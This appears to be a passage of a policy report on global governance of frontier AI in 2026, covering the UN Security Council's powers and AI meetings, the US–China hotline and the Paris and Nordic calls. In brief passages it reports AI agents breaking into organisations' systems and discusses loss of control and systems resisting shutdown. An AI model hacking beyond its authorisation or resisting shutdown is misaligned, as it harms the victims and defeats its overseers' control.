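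This is a reason to keep some way of checking an alarm without using the same software, and to train officers with false alarms so that they stay sceptical. Good sensors still matter, and each nuclear power has a selfish interest in its rivals having them, because it would be the target if a rival believed a false alarm. Early warning may therefore be one of the few military uses of AI where rivals can gain from each other's progress, provided the same systems do not help them find each other's submarines.

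### What states have agreed so far

In November 2024 Joe Biden, then the American president, and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest agreement, but it is a political statement with no means of verification, and it leaves out the early warning and intelligence on which the humans would rely. The Straits Times cites Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Jiang wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation.

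Xi still supports the general idea. He told President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the two countries should ensure AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On the same day, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text, published in China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The three leaders could still discuss AI in that dialogue, which would have the advantage of including Russia.

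The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024 and another, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, in late 2025. Neither is binding. In early December 2026, at the first conference to review the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states warned about AI in nuclear command systems and called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons entirely under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to a Telugu-language report by ETV Bharat (2026), so none of the 75 states has a nuclear command system of its own.

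Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, have a similar problem. Support for action is broad, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots shows in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks. Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the text and left open whether any future rules would be legally binding. A treaty without those countries could still set a standard, but it would not cover many of the forces most likely to meet in a crisis between great powers.

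The newest measure is the AI incident hotline between the United States and China, which the two governments announced after a summit in Washington in September 2026. The American statement uses the term "SI incidents", because Trump prefers "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement uses "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The lack of a public definition of "incident" matters more than the difference in names. The governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

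Progress since then has been modest. Military officials met on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the American side gave no details of specific agreements. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump and Xi pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. By early December there was no public sign that the AI channel was open.

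The usual model for a crisis channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, thinks the model could work for AI if the United States and China avoid its limitations. The centres are staffed around the clock and handle routine notifications as well as emergencies. This seems worth copying, because officials who exchange routine messages every week are more likely to believe an alarming one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, similarly want the two governments to get used to talking before a crisis forces them to.

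China and the United States do not have that habit yet. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. Chinese officials also refused American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, explains in The Straits Times that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. In the invented case, China retaliates four hours after detecting the agent.

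## Is AI a matter for the UN Security Council?

If an AI agent started a crisis between two states, either could take the matter to the UN Security Council, which governments created in 1945 to keep the peace. The Council has five permanent members, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A binding resolution on AI would need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Every UN member would then have a legal duty to obey it, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it.

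### What the UN Charter allows

Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, member states give the Security Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions. The Council's responsibility is not exclusive, so the General Assembly can also take up threats to peace and security. Adding a subject to the Council's agenda takes nine votes and cannot be vetoed.

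Article 34 lets the Council investigate any dispute, or any situation that might cause friction between states, to find out whether it is likely to endanger peace. The Council does not have to find a threat first. If, in the invented case, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese electricity company, China could ask the Council to investigate whether the intrusion was an accident. An outside inquiry might be useful because Beijing would have little reason to believe Washington's account. But by long practice, permanent members can veto a decision to investigate. A party to a dispute is supposed to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but members have seldom followed this rule, partly because they can call the dispute a "situation".

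The Security Council's strongest powers depend on Article 39, under which it decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If it finds one, it can order sanctions under Article 41, authorise force under Article 42 or choose much milder measures. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so in practice the term covers whatever the Council agrees to call one, which takes nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against. The Council addresses its orders to states, so a rule for AI developers would have to take effect through the laws of the countries where they work.

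### How the Council widened the idea of a threat

Two resolutions show how far the Council's work now extends beyond armies crossing borders. In early 2004 the world learned how the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology abroad through a private network. That April, in resolution 1540, the Council declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace. It ordered every state to ban non-state actors, such as terrorists, from making or acquiring these weapons, and to control the materials needed for them. The order had no end date and did not concern a particular country or attack, so the Council was in effect legislating for the world. Pakistan, then a Council member, objected to the Council legislating in this way but voted for the resolution.

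In September 2014 the Council went further and called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to the peace, although nobody had attacked anyone. In resolution 2177 members reasoned that the epidemic could undo the recovery of countries that had recently come out of civil war and lead to unrest. They asked states to send medical staff and equipment and to lift travel restrictions that were isolating the affected countries, but did not impose sanctions or issue binding orders.

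However, the Council does not add every proposed issue to the category. In December 2021, 12 of its 15 members supported a draft resolution on climate change as a security risk, but Russia vetoed it.

### Does frontier AI fit?

The answer depends on which AI danger the Council would be acting on.

| Danger | Closest precedent | Main similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a model to help make a pathogen | Resolution 1540 | Non-state actors seek a weapon that could kill people anywhere | The model has many peaceful uses |
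| A developer loses control of an AI system | Resolution 2177 | Harm crosses borders though nobody planned an attack | Ebola was already killing large numbers of people |
| Military AI systems, or a race for AI, lead to war | None needed | Preventing war between states is the Council's original job | The permanent members would have to restrain themselves |

The peace and stability argument therefore does not need a wider idea of what counts as a threat. Before the Council's September 2026 meeting, a European diplomat said in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* that the central question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war, and that this fell squarely within the Council's mandate. The common-good argument does need the wider idea, because it concerns harm that may involve no hostile state.

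The Council would need to take only a small legal step to address weapons made with AI's help. Resolution 1540 already requires states to control technology related to biological weapons if a relevant treaty covers it or if it is on a national control list. A government that put certain AI models on its list could plausibly argue that the resolution covered them. The Council could remove the doubt with a short resolution requiring all states to test whether a model can help make such weapons before its developer releases it.

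Loss of control is harder to classify as a threat to the peace. The Council can act before harm occurs, as it did in 2004, before terrorists had used a nuclear weapon. If the "evidence dilemma" described by the UN's Scientific Panel is real, waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose. But when the Council acted on Ebola, the disease had already killed more than 2,400 people, and the governments of the affected countries wanted help. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did little known damage, and states regularly hack each other without the Council finding a threat to the peace.

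Even a Council member that took loss of control seriously would have reason to word a finding of a threat to peace narrowly. In resolution 1540, the Council named weapons as the threat, not chemistry or nuclear physics. Frontier AI has beneficial uses, like chemistry, so a finding that frontier AI itself is a threat would be too broad. A finding about systems that could act autonomously and resist being shut down would be easier to defend.

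The two precedents also suited the permanent members. Resolution 1540 left their own nuclear weapons alone, and resolution 2177 cost them only some aid. A rule on frontier AI, however, would fall mainly on companies in two of them, the United States and China. This political obstacle probably matters more than any legal one.

### The meetings of 2023 to 2025

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, when Britain held the monthly rotating presidency. According to The Straits Times, China warned against letting AI become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss the subject. The United States called the second formal meeting, held in December 2024 and chaired by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state. Guterres urged members to keep competition over new technologies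 from destabilising international peace.

Members also arranged informal discussions called Arria-formula meetings, which do not produce decisions. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, lists one on disinformation and hate speech in December 2023 and another on safe and trustworthy AI in April 2025.

The third formal meeting, on 24 September 2025, was an open debate, in which countries outside the Council could also speak. South Korea convened it, and its president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired it. One aim was to consider what role the Council should have in reducing AI's risks and using its benefits. The UN's summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, records widely different answers. Poland's president wanted the Council to lead in writing rules for AI in armed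 conflict and to enforce them. Greece's prime minister asked it to govern AI as it had once dealt with nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. The American delegate rejected any centralised international control and described concern with "existential risks" as a danger to progress.

In the debate, Pakistan's defence minister said that the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan was the first in which autonomous munitions were used between nuclear-armed states, and warned that AI leaves less time for diplomacy. Guterres asked for a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, but states have not produced one.

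Four of the Council's 15 members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, followed the debate with a joint statement on 31 December 2025, made on their own behalf rather than the Council's. They promised to keep watching how AI affects the Council's work and said that any use of it must respect international law. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that they took no position on how to govern AI, because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any part in it.

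### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The earlier meetings covered AI and security in general. On 23 September 2026, during its presidency, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Security Council Report, cited in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members.

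Bengio told ambassadors that AI agents had done things that summer that would be crimes if a person had done them. Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that they would slow down if they could but that competition kept them from doing so. In Bengio's view, they could slow down. Both sides may be partly right, since the companies can be responsible for how fast they go and still have an incentive to go fast.

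Dario Amodei of Anthropic called AI the most important security issue facing the world, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He was concerned about misuse, especially to make biological weapons, and loss of control. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) quotes his promise that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each technology it releases safe. This goes further than his essay of 12 September, which did not commit the company to slowing down alone. But the promise does not cover internal tests, where the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

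Sam Altman said that OpenAI and its competitors should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He also told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express.

Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been attacked by OpenAI's agents in July, was the least alarmed by powerful AI itself. He saw the greatest risk in some people having it and others not, whether the divide is between attackers and defenders or between a few countries and the rest. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted. This matters for drafting security rules, since a safeguard that stops a model from helping attackers can also stop it from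 helping their victims.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports most of the measures the speakers proposed, and Stanciuc adds Bengio's call for licensing. Few of these measures need the Council's special powers.

| Proposal | Who made it | What the Council could add |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Amodei | A duty on every state, as in resolution 1540 |
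| Common standards for testing frontier models | Altman, Amodei | Little, since technical bodies can write them |
| Shared reporting of AI incidents | Bengio, Altman, Amodei | A duty to report the gravest ones |
| Ways to check whether states keep their commitments | Amodei | Consequences for a state that refuses |
| Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did | Delangue | Little, since national laws can require it |
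| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio | A duty on states to run a licensing system |

The ban on biological weapons is the easiest to agree on, and much of it is already law. A 1972 treaty forbids states to develop such weapons, and since 2004 states have had to forbid everyone else from doing so. Restating the ban to mention AI would add little. Requiring states to make developers test their models and restrict the dangerous ones would be more useful, but also more controversial.

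### How members saw the Council's role

France wanted states to write rules together within the UN and to create a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared the task to regulating nuclear technology at the start of the atomic age.

Britain made the broadest claim for the Council. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that governments had founded the Council to deal with the greatest collective challenges of the time and could not leave the protection of their people to private companies. He asked for rigorous testing, more openness from developers and stronger defences. Yet Britain's own next effort will be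 in the G20, a group of large economies, where it will use its 2027 presidency to work towards a single set of global standards.

The United States accepted discussion of AI in the Council but wanted it to go no further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Council should share good practice so that countries could build their own capacity. He also said that talks there must not drift towards global governance, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Russia said that each state should decide its own controls and that international talks should be held among governments and decided by consensus. China called for more cooperation on regulation and emergencies and objected to technological blocs, but none of the accounts reports that it demanded a binding resolution.

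With two permanent members opposed to international controls, a binding resolution had almost no chance. The meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* (in Polish). The week's most concrete measure was the planned AI incident hotline, which came from a summit between the American and Chinese presidents. The Council returned to AI on 24 November in an open debate on conflict and rapid technological change. Guterres argued there that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the manufacturers responsible, and that AI companies should meet the same standard, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc* (in Vietnamese). None of the Council's meetings on AI appears to have led to a resolution on AI by early December 2026.

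### The veto

One objection to bringing AI before the Security Council is that the states most responsible for the risks can block any action. The United States and China dominate frontier AI, and both have a veto.

The veto may do less harm to efforts to limit AI development than it seems to. A limit on frontier AI cannot work without American and Chinese cooperation, and the Council could not force either country to comply even if that country had no veto. Any resolution that passes has at least been accepted by both. The veto does more harm after an accident, when the state that hosts the developer has most of the evidence and can veto an inquiry.

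Other countries have some ways around a veto. The Secretary-General can bring any threat to the Council's attention under Article 99, and no member can veto that. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate within ten working days of every veto, so the state that cast it faces public questions. Under a 1950 procedure, the Assembly can also recommend action itself when a veto blocks the Council. These steps can embarrass a government but cannot compel it to open a laboratory to investigators.

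### Would a security framing crowd out development and rights?

Many poorer countries worry more about never having AI of their own than about losing control of it. In the 2025 debate, Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity for storing and processing data. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". If diplomats come to see AI mainly as a weapon, rich countries will find it easier to justify restricting exports of chips and models, and harder to justify paying for computers in poorer countries.

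After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council adopted resolution 1373, which required all states to criminalise terrorism but did not define it. Many governments then passed broad laws and used some of them against peaceful opponents. A resolution requiring states to suppress "dangerous AI" without defining it could endanger rights in the same way, by giving governments an excuse to ban open models or monitor what citizens ask chatbots.

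These dangers are not a reason for the Council to leave AI alone. The harm in 2001 came largely from the missing definition, and drafters of an AI resolution can include one. Security and development can also be discussed in separate forums. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes how the Council took up the military side of AI in September 2025 and the General Assembly discussed its social, economic and scientific effects the next day. The Ebola resolution also suggests that a security finding need not lead to restrictions, since the Council used it to ask for doctors and open borders. A comparable resolution on AI could ask states to help poorer countries defend their hospitals and power grids.

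But separate forums do not guarantee equal attention. Heads of government and the press tend to follow the Council, and a ministry with one AI specialist cannot send that person to both meetings. The objection applies most strongly to a broad, permanent security programme for AI, and much less to a single narrow resolution about biological weapons.

### Is the Council too slow and unrepresentative?

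The Stimson Center points out that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, and that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. Pakistan's complaint about resolution 1540 would apply more strongly to AI, because a general-purpose technology affects far more of ordinary life than nuclear smuggling does.

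The Council's speed depends mostly on whether its permanent members agree. It adopted resolution 1373 just 17 days after the September 11 attacks in 2001. In 2020 it took 100 days to back Guterres's call for a worldwide ceasefire during the Covid-19 pandemic, largely because the United States and China were arguing over whether to mention the World Health Organization. The two are also rivals in AI, so the 2020 case is probably the better guide to how quickly the Council would act on it. Even 17 days would be too slow for a crisis that unfolds in hours, which would require a hotline instead.

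Although the Security Council is slow and unrepresentative, it could still be useful for enforcing rules that a wider group had negotiated. Nuclear inspections work roughly like this. States accept them by treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries them out, can report violations to the Council. The agency reported North Korea in 2003 and Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions on both in 2006. An AI treaty could use the same arrangement, which would give poorer countries a say in the rules without asking them to trust the Council's 15 members to write them.

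The Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran, but neither has a veto. The Council could put pressure on a smaller country that sheltered a reckless AI developer, which would matter more if frontier AI spread. But it could not impose sanctions on the United States or China for breaking an AI agreement, because either could veto them. Each would therefore need its own means of detecting and responding to a violation by the other.

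## Would national rules or agreements among a few states be enough?

The Security Council cannot impose sanctions on the United States or China, so any limit on frontier AI needs both countries' consent. A deal between two governments should be much easier to reach than one among 193. Without C4, the premise that national rules and deals among a few states cannot make up the shortfall in safety, the common-good argument would not call for governance to be global.

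Universal agreement is hard to get. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, who called agreement among all its members "almost impossible". If each state were 99% likely to accept a text and decided independently, two states would both accept it 98% of the time, but all 193 UN members would do so only about 14% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, but any state whose consent is necessary can still refuse or demand something in return. This is a good reason to keep the group small if a small group would be enough.

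### Four smaller alternatives

If the danger from AI were distributed like the computing power counted by the UN's Scientific Panel, American law could cover three quarters of it, a treaty between the United States and China could cover nine tenths, and an agreement among all other countries could cover one tenth. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, because a developer with few computers can still publish a dangerous model, but its concentration explains why so many proposals start with the United States and China.

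Some critics of international talks think existing laws would solve much of the problem. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (in German) that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He thinks the European Union and the United States could stop reckless behaviour quickly by enforcing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. The argument is strong for incidents like the Medicare breach, since hacking was a crime long before AI agents did it. It is weaker for irreparable harm, and it depends on prosecutors in the country where the developer works.

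Countries without a frontier developer can set conditions for selling AI in their markets. Suppose a precaution would cost a company 5% of its revenue. A country that provides 20% of that revenue can insist on the precaution, because the company would lose more by leaving, but a country that provides 0.01% cannot. If the precaution were a long delay that cost the company 40% of its revenue, even the larger country could not insist on it. Market power therefore works best when the precaution costs little and countries act together.

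Developers can adopt safety commitments faster than parliaments can pass laws, and they control their own internal tests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement by AI employees but would prefer laboratories to design ways of slowing down voluntarily before the US government steps in. But some companies will refuse to join. In the earlier example of five companies that each have a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the joint chance falls from 9.6% to 4.2% if three of them cut theirs to 0.1%. That reduction is well worth having, but the other two companies account for nearly all the remaining risk.

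A US–China agreement could limit the most intense competition in frontier AI, and each government could threaten to stop complying if the other cheated. But the two would have little reason to protect anyone else. Their planned hotline, for example, would let Washington warn Beijing about an American AI agent in a Chinese power company's systems, but it would not oblige Washington to tell Australia about one in a Medicare website. The two governments might also agree on rules that mainly kept other countries from catching up.

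A coalition of states that already agree can pool staff, share tests and bargain jointly with companies. In November 2026, Britain and Norway said they would explore sharing good practice in testing AI (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). Neither country could stop an American or Chinese developer from training a dangerous model, but better testers could tell them sooner what such a model can do.

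| Arrangement | What it can do well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| National law | Bind developers at home and set conditions for sales | Tests in foreign laboratories, and small countries' lack of bargaining power |
| Company commitments | Change internal practice quickly | Companies that refuse, and promises that become expensive to keep |
| US–China agreement | Restrain the two main rivals | Harm to third countries, and their say in the rules |
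| Coalition of the willing | Share tests, staff and market power | Developers in countries that stay out |

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two coalitions formed in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

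Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, as Hindustan Times (2026) noted. By about 21 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

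The Call has no legal force, creates no institution and does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting. Støre has compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but that agency has inspectors and is backed by a treaty. The next step was an online meeting of leaders from 31 countries in late October, and experts from interested countries are now to discuss possible international mechanisms, as Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports in Romanian.

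One participant, Moldova, had a more urgent concern. It was suffering a large cyberattack, probably aided by AI, and its president, Maia Sandu, used the meeting to stress the need for access to defensive tools and expertise, according to Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate* (also in Romanian). Other members of a coalition could provide these without cooperation from Washington or Beijing.

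### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which both governments and companies signed. Early lists of signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX.

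OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Call, but Google and Meta did not. Neither the United States nor China had signed when it opened, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

The most useful promise is that developers will have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. A rule that applied only to released products would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The signatories also promise to publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and policymakers promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when it crosses borders.

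Other parts of the Call are weaker. The signatories will only explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise without changing anything. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) said that the Call lacked enforcement power. The Call also does not set a shared limit on how much risk is acceptable.

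Macron has since suggested giving it some force by making access to markets depend on agreeing to its principles. This resembles the club that Nordhaus proposed for climate policy, whose members would put tariffs on imports from countries outside it. A group that included large European markets and Japan could probably secure testing and incident reports this way. It would have much more trouble making a company give up a lead in the race, for the same reason that the 40% precaution fails in the example. The club's members might also hesitate to cut off an AI system their companies relied on.

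### The American case against global governance

The United States has objected repeatedly to global governance of AI, and its statements together make a more substantial case than the slogans suggest. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account, paraphrases the United States as telling the Security Council in September 2025 that it would not let the UN dictate American AI policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026 and at the Council that September. The day before that Council meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

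Unlike an international body, which answers to nobody in particular, an elected government answers to the people who live under its rules. Kratsios told the UN Security Council that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should "do the same for your people", according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He also denied that the United States was neglecting safety. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he pointed to government work with frontier laboratories on testing, new clearinghouses for fixing software flaws, and guidance on using existing laws against harmful uses of AI.

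This argument works for hiring software or chatbots, but not for harm that crosses borders. Australians have no vote on the American laws that govern OpenAI's tests, and their parliament cannot supervise a laboratory in San Francisco. If rules are legitimate because they come from the people they affect, Australians should have some say in rules on tests that can reach their government's computers. Americans would be in the same position if a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital's computers. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that loss of control was a danger "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), and this applies to the United States too.

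Trump believes that whoever wins the AI race wins overall, and that the United States is well ahead. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he explained why he did not want deeper cooperation on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Irish Times reports that the two presidents spent little time on AI, although they agreed to set up a hotline.

The lead is much larger in computing power than in test scores. A larger lead might leave more time for safety work, as supporters of this strategy hope, but it would not protect Americans from an accident in a less advanced laboratory. Some forms of cooperation would also preserve the lead. For example, a government can tell another that an AI agent has escaped without revealing how to train a better model. Trump's reason is therefore a strong objection to joint research on capabilities, but a much weaker one to sharing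 incident reports.

Kratsios supports "permissionless innovation", roughly the idea that developers should be able to build new things without asking first. A defender can point out that early rules may target the wrong danger because the risks are still poorly understood. For example, a treaty that limited the computing power used in training might become useless if researchers found ways to train dangerous models with much less. A parliament can amend a bad law within months, while changing a treaty usually takes the consent of many governments. Different national rules also let countries learn from one another's mistakes.

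This seems the best part of the American case, and it should affect what an agreement contains. States should be reluctant to write detailed technical limits into an agreement that is hard to change. But duties to test models, report accidents and give evaluators access would help governments learn, and are less likely to go out of date. Knowing too little is also a poor reason to delay an agreement when a mistake might be irreparable.

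In New Delhi, Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the Council, he also said that a global regulator would not secure prosperity. A mistake by a single global authority could hold back medicine and economic growth everywhere, whereas one country's bad law leaves other countries free to do better.

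That would be a serious objection to a body that could decide who may train a model. The 2026 proposals are much milder. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says the risk management framework Guterres wants is neither a treaty nor a regulation. The institution proposed in the September Call would set standards, help with verification and convene meetings. Sceptics may reasonably reply that institutions tend to acquire powers, and that a body able to verify compliance would be a natural choice to enforce it later. States could reduce that danger by requiring a new agreement before the body gained any power to give orders.

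The American position also includes a case for adopting AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios recalled that Vice President J. D. Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the debate from safety towards opportunity. According to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*, Kratsios thinks real sovereignty in AI means owning and using the best technology, without first trying to build every part of it at home. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, calls a similar idea "innovation sovereignty" in Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). These ideas suit American companies that want to sell chips and models abroad, but they may also benefit countries that need the technology.

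The United States does cooperate with other countries on some AI issues. It leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that want secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. In November 2026 it signed a declaration with nine of them, and the State Department said that no country could secure the foundations of the superintelligence era alone, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. At least five of the nine (Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) have also signed one of the autumn calls. They evidently see no conflict between working with Washington on supply chains and wanting international safety rules. Since the American government accepts that countries depend on each other for supply chains, it needs a further reason to act alone on safety.

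### Capture, concentrated power and authoritarian influence

People who want strict rules for AI also have reasons to be wary of global institutions. One is regulatory capture, where the companies a regulator is supposed to control end up shaping its decisions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters include trade unions, religious groups and AI safety organisations, holds that AI companies should not have undue influence over the rules that govern them.

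International forums face this danger. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched a commission on using AI for good. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but no academics or civil society groups. Stokel-Walker describes an open letter in which critics complained about this omission. The Paris Call's vague promise on outside evaluators also looks like wording that developers would have welcomed.

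But companies capture national governments too. A company probably finds it easier to win over one friendly government than 30 with different interests. An international body can make capture harder by publishing its drafts, paying for its own experts and giving seats to people from outside the industry. Excluding companies entirely would be a mistake, because they have most of the evidence about their own models.

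Concentrated power is a separate problem that could arise even without company influence. An institution that alone decided who could build advanced AI would be valuable to any government that gained control of it. It might also protect existing developers by refusing licences to new ones. The obvious remedy is to separate the tasks, so that one body writes standards, another checks compliance, and governments decide what to do about violations. This makes decisions slower, which is acceptable for standards but dangerous in an emergency. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, signed the July employees' statement but hoped that the tools for governing AI would not become sprawling or excessive.

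A third worry is that authoritarian governments, which have seats in any universal body, might use an international standard to justify censorship. They might agree that "unsafe" AI includes models that criticise the state. Negotiators could reduce this risk by limiting the mandate to dangers such as biological weapons, serious hacking and loss of control, and by stating that it does not cover political speech.

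Staying away is a poor defence against such influence, because it leaves more of the drafting of standards to those who take part. Technical standards bodies are already working on how to test AI, and Chinese institutions are prominent in that work. A state-backed Chinese academy leads an ITU effort to turn a standard for testing AI models into a shared testing system. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while their Chinese counterparts have planned and organised.

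### What China wants

China says it supports global governance of AI under the UN. In September 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for a consensus-based framework "at an early date", according to The Irish Times. In a criticism of Pax Silica, he accused a few powers of forming exclusive groups and forcing countries to pick sides. China wants every country to be free to choose the AI products that suit its needs.

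Some of China's actions fit these words. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (Guterres, 2026), a speech at a conference in Shanghai, the Secretary-General credited China with helping to advance the General Assembly's first resolution on building AI capacity. He also praised Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization that grew out of it, and China's strategy of publishing open models. He was likely to be generous as a guest in Shanghai, but poorer countries do benefit from models they can download and adapt.

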